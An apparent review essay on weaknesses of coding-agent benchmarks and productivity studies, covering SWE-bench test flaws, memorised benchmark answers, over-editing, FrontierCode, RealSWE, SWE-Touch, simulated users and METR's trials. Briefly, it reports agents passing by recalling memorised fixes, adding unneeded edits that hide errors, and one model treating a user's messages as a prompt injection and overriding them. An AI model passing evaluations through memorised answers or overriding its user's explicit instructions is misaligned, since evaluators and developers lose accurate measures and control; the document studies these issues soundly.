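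*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive search and found far more faulty patches. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.78%) from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

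New tests can be unfair too. Yu and colleagues manually found 53 tasks in which their tests required patches to match details of the human fix, and they corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, about 15% of the total. In their main example, the web framework Django needed to pass a database password to another program in a new way, and 25 patches passed the original tests but would fail if the password were a number instead of text. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably call this either a bug in the patch or an extra requirement in the test.

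Most of the rejections seem to be sound, however. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. If 15% to 20% of passing patches don't work, weak tests might account for a third to a half of the corrected rejections in METR's study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

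OpenAI's 2024 screening didn't remove all the tests that reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
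| The test requires a particular implementation | 49 | A test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| The test checks behaviour that the issue doesn't request | 26 | A SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the agent receives only one of them |
| Other flaws | 7 | – |

METR's results suggest otherwise. The maintainers in its study reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely, and because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons. METR's sample was also small, so one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

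OpenAI's second reason was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions or answers. The SWE-bench projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models over up to 15 turns to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, produced a Django fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI doesn't say what share of tasks each model had memorised.

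Contamination makes the problem of narrow tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a detail that nobody could infer from the issue. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

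An agent that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports a score of 89.4% for the best of 18 more recent models, which would mean that it passed at least about 29 of the flawed tasks. Memorization is one likely reason. But some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions.

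OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a separate review by engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall, but the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely.

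The broken tasks make scores wrong in both directions, so a single correction factor can't repair them. Some tasks lower scores because their tests are too strict, or because their requests leave out requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. Others raise scores because their tests let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset.

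### Larger patches and unneeded code

Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench would give the same score to a three-line fix and to one that also rewrites fifty unrelated lines. Zhu and colleagues had measured this kind of unneeded change in small repairs, and Goel and colleagues at Microsoft looked for it in whole projects. They used 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written with GitHub's command-line agent, 6,728 of them for SWE-bench Verified and the rest for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks.

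They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unnecessary if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. A maintainer may welcome most of the extra edits, since 61% were tests and 13% were documentation. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the code to measure how good the agents' tests were. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests.

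In an average agent patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, slightly less than the 14% in developers' patches. That comparison depends heavily on what counts as needed. The benchmark's tests miss some behaviour, so Goel and colleagues also ran a stricter check, which counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch did. Under this check, developers' patches had the lower share of unneeded blocks, by 4.5 points. But using the developer's patch as the standard favours developers, so neither result establishes who writes less unneeded code.

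A reviewer can't ignore the unneeded blocks. Of those that Goel and colleagues could probe, 89% changed what the program does, for example by hiding an error that it used to report. It's also hard to predict from a model's test score how many unneeded blocks it will leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

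Agents can remove some of the unneeded code in their patches. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify each change and drop those they couldn't, about two thirds of the dropped blocks were unneeded. But the models found only 36% of the unneeded code, and their cuts broke 1.8% of the patches.

### FrontierCode: grading for a maintainer's approval

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to build a maintainer's judgement into the score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. Besides the tests, they wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. The grading combines several checks:

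| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests, which a language model may adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Does the rest of the project still work? | The project's own build, style and regression checks |
| Are the agent's tests useful? | They must fail on the original code |
| Does the patch stay within its task? | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's review |
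| Does the code suit the project? | A language model reviews it against the maintainer's written criteria |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails even one blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the points.

Adapting the tests would solve the pylint problem, since the grader could replace `get_annotation` with whatever name the agent had used. But the language model adapting them might change the agent's code instead, and could repair a real fault before the test detects it. To find weaknesses in the grading, the task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then checks that a correct but unusual one passes.

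One published FrontierCode task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The program behaves correctly, but the patch fails a blocker because redirecting the function's output later would separate the first line of a warning from the rest. The objection is reasonable, and ordinary tests would not catch the problem. A human contributor could fix it in a minute after one review comment, but the agent scores zero. Like METR's study, FrontierCode has the limitation that the agent cannot revise its work.

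Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps this method but draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project originally merged, partly because reviewers often found faults in the original. These are the scores for the eight models that Cognition compares on both recent versions:

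| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

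These scores are not merge rates. A patch can meet all of the maintainers' minimum requirements and still lose points for style, so the share of patches that meet those requirements is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to advertise its own model as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. A company that writes both a test and a model can fit one to the other, even by accident. There is no sign of this in the version 2.0 scores. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, its lead over Kimi K3, the model it was built from, should have shrunk, but it hardly changed (5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0). SWE-2 did fall from third place to sixth among the eight models, and Cognition published that result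 even though it makes its own model look worse.

Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info", while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Cognition's main accuracy claim is also unclear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, but in another they apply the 81% to all grading errors and to "other leading benchmarks". An independent group could test the claim using METR's method of giving maintainers a mixture of passing and failing patches to review without telling them the scores.

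## RealSWE and SWE-Touch: short requests and users who keep editing

In SWE-bench, a coding agent gets a detailed issue and works without interruption until it submits a patch. Developers usually write less at the start, then correct the agent and edit the code themselves. Two benchmarks from August 2026 each change one of these conditions: RealSWE shortens the request, and SWE-Touch has a simulated user edit the code while the agent is working. Every model in the two main comparisons solved fewer tasks as a result.

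### How developers write to coding agents

Both benchmarks draw on *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The sessions come from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed a logging tool and chosen to publish the logs. The current release has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts, or about 13 per session. People using Claude Code interrupted it or objected to its work in about half of their turns, while it stopped to ask them for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

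In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) started with the first prompt of each session in an earlier release of 5,851 sessions. They kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix, then discarded 871 because it wasn't clear that the developer had written them. Those were mostly plans generated by Claude Code and text inserted by other tools. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of the remaining 718 into kinds of information, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug.

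In 88% of these prompts, the developer gave only the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are that sparse. Among bug fixes, 5.4% of the real prompts stated the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of the benchmark tasks. The difference in length is smaller, with real prompts averaging 1,427 characters and four SWE benchmarks averaging between 1,672 and 2,776. Developers probably paste long error messages and code into the real prompts, which would raise their average length.

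The 88% figure overstates how little developers tell an agent, because it covers only the first prompt of a longer conversation. It also leaves out most kinds of work. Writing new code and debugging account for about a quarter of all prompts in the current release. The most common specific request is to explain existing code, which neither benchmark tests.

### RealSWE: the same tasks with less information

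Kim, Gwon and colleagues started with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 divided the text of each task by kind of information and rewrote it in a casual style, leaving code and error messages unchanged. The researchers kept only tasks that contained every kind of information, so that they could produce versions with any combination. For 101 bug fixes, they had to add details of the software environment. After removing 22 faulty tasks, they had 381 task families, each made up of several versions of one request with the same hidden tests.

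The released benchmark uses one version from each family. In 278 of them the request gives only the problem, and in the other 103 it adds an extra detail. This example comes from the documentation tool Sphinx, with the original issue in summary:

| Kind of information | Original issue | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Sphinx reports "mysql" as a duplicate glossary term, with the error message | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", with the error message |
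| Desired behaviour | "MySQL" and "mysql" should count as different terms | – |
| Steps to reproduce | Commands that download a project and build its documentation | – |
| Environment | Operating system and versions of Python and Sphinx | – |
| Additional details | The error had appeared only hours earlier | – |

Seven models attempted both versions of all 381 tasks, three times each. The share they solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. The strongest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, from 34.1% to 30.1%, so the gap between them narrowed from 19.8 points to 15.8. An equal proportional loss would account for most of that narrowing. If every model had lost 13.6% of its score, the average relative loss, the gap would have shrunk to about 17.1 points.

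The ranking changed too. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim, Gwon and colleagues report a swing of 3.7 points between these two models, but they count a task as solved only if at least two of the three runs solved it. With simple averages, the swing is 1.5 points.

To find out which information mattered, RealSWE removed one kind at a time and retested four of the models. Casual wording alone had no consistent effect. For bug fixes, removing the extra details, the environment and the steps to reproduce together lowered scores by 1.8 points. Removing the description of the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model.

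Part of the drop may come from the tests, which stay the same when the request gets shorter and can then reject reasonable behaviour. This is likely for tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which include a list of requirements describing what the tests check, because the short versions can omit those requirements. Like SWE-bench, RealSWE allows no follow-up message to correct a misunderstanding. The selection of tasks probably also enlarges the drop, since a typical benchmark task has less information to lose than the selected ones. The seven models don't include the strongest ones available, which may be better at working out what a developer wants.

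### SWE-Touch: a user who breaks the code

In *SWE-Touch*'s own analysis of SWE-chat, 59% of sessions contained code changes made by the developer. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, therefore added user edits to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and made the edits wrong on purpose:

1. Three models attempt the task, and the researchers find the lines that their attempts have in common.
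2. A GPT-5.5 agent, which can see the human fix and the tests, writes a small, plausible but mistaken edit near those lines. The average edit changes seven lines.
3. The researchers check that the code fails the tests with this edit alone and still fails when they add the human fix.
4. When the agent under test reads or changes the affected lines, the program inserts the edit. GPT-4o writes a message from a user who is sure the edit is right. This happens up to three times, and by the third the user insists that the agent stop undoing it.
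5. The agent succeeds if its final code passes the original SWE-bench tests.

Of the 200 tasks, 150 had edits that passed the full check. In another 42, the human fix no longer fitted the edited code, and in the remaining 8 the user only sent messages.

In one task, Django renames a record but tries to save it to the default database instead of the one in use. The simulated user adds a check that skips the rename on every database except the default. GLM 5.1 correctly added the missing database setting but left the user's check above it, so the corrected line never ran on the databases that needed it.

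These are the average success rates over three runs:

| Model | Alone | With conflicting edits | Tasks solved alone that it still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 78.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 81.5% |
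| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 60.8% |

The average loss was 7.7 points. Short requests had narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest models, but conflicting edits widened it from 28.0 to 42.6 points.

The interruption itself doesn't seem to cause the loss. When the simulated user made a small helpful edit, the average score for seven of the models changed by only 0.1 points. Under conflicting edits, the same models lost an average of 7.2 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the user made the helpful edit only once. In a smaller experiment with four models, messages without an edit also had little consistent effect.

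Tan and colleagues had a language model classify 526 failed runs on tasks that the same agent had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code. In one Django task that it failed, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions to a model inside the text it reads. It ignored the messages and wrote the right fix, but left three copies of the user's code in the file.

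That reaction is understandable, because the simulated user is always wrong and never learns, and the agent can pass only by overriding an explicit instruction. With a real developer, the best response might be to explain the conflict and ask, but an agent that does this gets no credit in the tests. Nobody knows how often developers' edits conflict with the task, either. If it happened in one task in ten, a 7.7-point loss on those tasks would lower the overall success rate by less than one point.

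### Old tasks and recorded sessions

Both benchmarks reuse solved problems from SWE-bench, so they share its narrow tests, possible memorisation and lack of review. Each task's goal is also fixed from the start, whereas a developer may change the goal after seeing a first version.

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025), an earlier attempt at realism with the same limits, rewrites benchmark issues as chat-style requests based on patterns in real developers' messages. Kim, Gwon and colleagues object that the rewriting changes several things at once, so it can't show which change lowers a score. RealSWE's main advantage is that it can separate these effects.

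Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, takes its prompts from real coding sessions, so nobody has to imitate a developer's style. But the benchmark is closed, so outsiders can't inspect or rerun the tasks. Cursor also develops its own models, which gives it an interest in the results.

In *FlightRecorder*, Dick, Bliem and colleagues (2026) describe a VS Code extension of the same name that collects new data by recording accepted completions, edits by GitHub Copilot's agent and the chat that led to them. They tried it on 18 computer science students, who spent an hour on a small Python project, alone or in pairs. They obtained valid data from 16 of the students. The pairs worked almost entirely through the agent and wrote hardly any code by hand.

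Such a record preserves the order in which people and agents change the code. But it omits rejected completions, so researchers can't calculate an acceptance rate from it. It also saves an agent's edit before the developer has reviewed it, so researchers have to infer a rejection from later versions of the file.

A recorded session is hard to reuse as a test because each user message responds to what the original agent did. "Don't commit yet" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't tried to commit. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model play the user. The model is given what the real user wanted and when they spoke up, and after each of the new agent's turns it either sends a message or stays silent.

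The user's part in the conversation can change which agent looks best. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 58 sessions with five models and a simulated user they designed. They scored each model on how much of the work it completed and how many messages the user had to send. GPT-6 Sol came first in the 35 sessions where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the session, and fourth in the 23 where some did. The groups are small, but the result suggests that a benchmark with a single request may favour agents that are weaker in conversation.

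### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users can sound convincing. Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with a simulation, and asked which was real. The annotators chose the simulation 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulation's messages are based on the real user's messages, so the result is weak evidence that a simulated user would react to a new situation as the real one would.

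Kim, Wu and Kim compared simulated replies with the users' actual replies at the same point. On a scale from 0 to 100, a language model rated the similarity at 51 for the SWE-Together simulator and 53 for their own simulator. Over three replies in a row, the scores fell to 40 and 45.

The two simulators made different mistakes when run with new agents. SWE-Together's simulator was too passive, and in 96% of replays it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. The SWE-WhatIf simulator did this in only 6% of replays, but in 52% it asked for work that the real user had never requested. These figures come from the developers of the rival simulator, and a language model labelled the mistakes. A passive simulator could make an agent look better by correcting it less, or worse by withholding help.

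*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports better agreement. In 60% of 171 cases, the simulated follow-up contained everything the real developer had asked for, and in 11% the two had nothing in common. These figures leave out 39 other cases in which the developer, the simulation or both said nothing substantial, so the comparison misses many of the simulation's errors about when to speak.

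Kim, Wu and Kim also asked 16 users of coding agents to judge simulations of themselves. The participants marked 49% of the replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five found their simulations too formal or wordy, and three thought their simulations kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

The largest comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more polite and gave more information at once. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people.

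The error doesn't always go that way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, where a developer can read the code and run it. SWE-Touch's user is also stubborn rather than overly cooperative.

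### Privacy, reproducibility and cost

Recorded sessions can contain private code, passwords and personal details. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues used only public projects with the developers' consent, and used software to remove names, addresses and passwords from the conversations. Other researchers can therefore use the data, but it mostly represents early adopters working on open-source code. It doesn't include company projects, where much professional programming happens.

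Requiring tasks to be reproducible narrows the sample further. Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions and could turn only 109 of them, or 1%, into tasks. Each task needed a public project in a recoverable state, a clear goal and a result they could check without outside services. This excluded open-ended work and work that depends on a company's live systems. Kim, Wu and Kim gave up reproducibility in their study of 16 users, who supplied their own sessions. They deleted the uploaded data and released none of it, which protects the participants but prevents anyone from repeating the study.

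Simulated users are cheaper than human participants. At the prices Kim, Gwon and colleagues report, running all 381 RealSWE tasks three times costs about $15 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $380 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to test one agent on short customer-service conversations. They suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For coding, even the smaller set would be expensive, because a single task can take a developer hours.

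## METR's trials: measuring the time developers take

The most direct way to test whether an assistant is useful is to have developers do real work with and without it and compare how long they take. METR did this in a randomised trial. The A/B experiments at Microsoft and JetBrains instead compared versions of an assistant and mostly counted suggestions or characters.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

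For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway. Every task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described the task, such as a bug to fix, and forecast how long it would take with AI and without.
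2. METR allowed or forbade AI at random. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, then submitted a pull request and made any changes the project's reviewers asked for.
4. The developer reported the total time, including the work after review.

Many earlier experiments measured output instead of time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But that number can also rise because people with AI split one job into several. METR's trials avoid this problem because developers defined each task before they learned whether they could use AI.

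Other experiments did measure time, but on invented tasks. In the best-known one, developers using GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster. METR objects that this task is unlike most software work and that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval that METR (2026) later gave as +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 specialists in economics predicting savings of 39% and 54 in machine learning predicting 38%.

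The developers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up, although they could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

The 19% figure is adjusted for difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, partly because the harder tasks happened to fall into that group. METR corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

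$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \gamma \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The effect of AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17.

### Explanations for the slowdown

METR considered five causes of the slowdown likely. The developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and had many unwritten rules that the models did not follow. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to the ones they accepted. They also expected AI to help, which may be why they kept using it.

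METR warns against relying on any single explanation for the slowdown, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups properly. It had stronger evidence against some explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slowed by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause. Developers also didn't get faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

METR could not determine whether its sample was biased, since developers who rely heavily on AI might not join a study that forbids it half the time. This was one of many doubts about the early 2025 trial, which had 16 participants, but it became the main problem with the next trial.

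Even without that bias, the result covers only a few experts working on code they knew well, in tasks of about two hours. METR said at the time that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up these same developers. The tools tested are now long out of date, so the 19% figure is historical. The finding that experienced developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points is less dated, because it concerns people more than models.

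### The second trial

METR began again in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that they did not trust the results:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
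| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain. If large, familiar projects caused the original slowdown, the new recruits should have gained more than the other group, since their projects included smaller and younger ones. Their estimated gain was instead smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

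METR distrusts the data because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

### How selection hides large gains

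Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four.

1. If the developer submits all ten, the average time with AI is (6 × 114 + 4 × 48) / 10 = 87.6 minutes. The trial finds a saving of 27%.
2. The developer doesn't want to risk doing the last four by hand and leaves them out. The trial now finds a saving of 5%.
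3. A second developer, who would save 60% on everything, declines to take part. The trial still finds 5%.

Randomisation can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial. A larger trial with the same problem would estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

Developers may also leave tasks unfinished after the tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, the average time without AI comes out too low, which again makes the measured time saving too small.

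All this assumes that AI helps most on the missing tasks. Developers choose those tasks by how much they expect AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to check the assumption. AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem to be somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it widened the difference, and does not give margins of error.

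TFD also made a rough correction, which assumes that half the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains in the sample. The overall saving would then be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that give a high estimate, but the true saving could be higher, because the missing tasks could have larger gains than any METR observed.

METR thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

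Task time also became harder to define. By late 2025, some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes instructing it and checking the result, the task took either 10 minutes or 50, depending on whether the agent's running time counts. This problem was rare in the first trial because its developers mostly worked with the AI on one task at a time.

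### Designs that avoid forbidding AI

METR listed several alternative designs, each with a drawback. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay would keep more people and tasks in the study but cost more. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop developers from picking tasks, but it would make people even less willing to join, and a trial of the same size would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks altogether, but it would be less realistic than letting developers do their own work.

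METR has since piloted the last of these. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had a reason to avoid taking part for fear of working without one. Counting only active human time also deals with the waiting problem. But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it covers only one task, with an easily measured goal.

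Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that assigned AI access by person instead of by task. The company recruited researchers who did not yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more projects that analysed data than the control group did. They did not submit or post more papers, though six months may be too short to finish one.

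The same study shows why random assignment matters. Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not. The keenest researchers may have adopted the agents first, so that comparison alone cannot show that the agents increased output.

### Asking developers how much faster they are

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

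Part of the gap between speed and value is real. Suppose AI cuts a job from ten hours to one, but the job is worth only two hours of the developer's time, so they would never have done it by hand. The speed figure counts nine hours saved, but the developer is only one hour better off. METR's example is an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds because it has become easy, not because the project needs it.

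Estimates based on records of AI use have the same bias. In an analysis of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) treats the time saved as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. Epoch AI likewise points out that without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

The survey answers may also be unreliable. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but the first trial measured a slowdown among different people during the same period. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

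### Counting code and finished work

Company records cover far more people than any trial. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The inference assumes that a line of code is still as good and as concise as it was, and some of his colleagues disagree with his inference.

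METR's first trial is a reason for caution about that assumption. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but the tasks took 19% longer. That is roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19 ≈ 1.24). A study that measured productivity by counting lines would have reported a gain, even though the tasks took longer.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows the code further, using records of 700,000 workers at 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026, supplied by the analytics company Jellyfish. It compares changes at firms after they adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all.

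After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects firms finished rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which might have explained the difference.

They attribute the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. METR's first trial would have missed much of this extra work, because it measured the time of the developer who wrote the change but not the reviewers' time.

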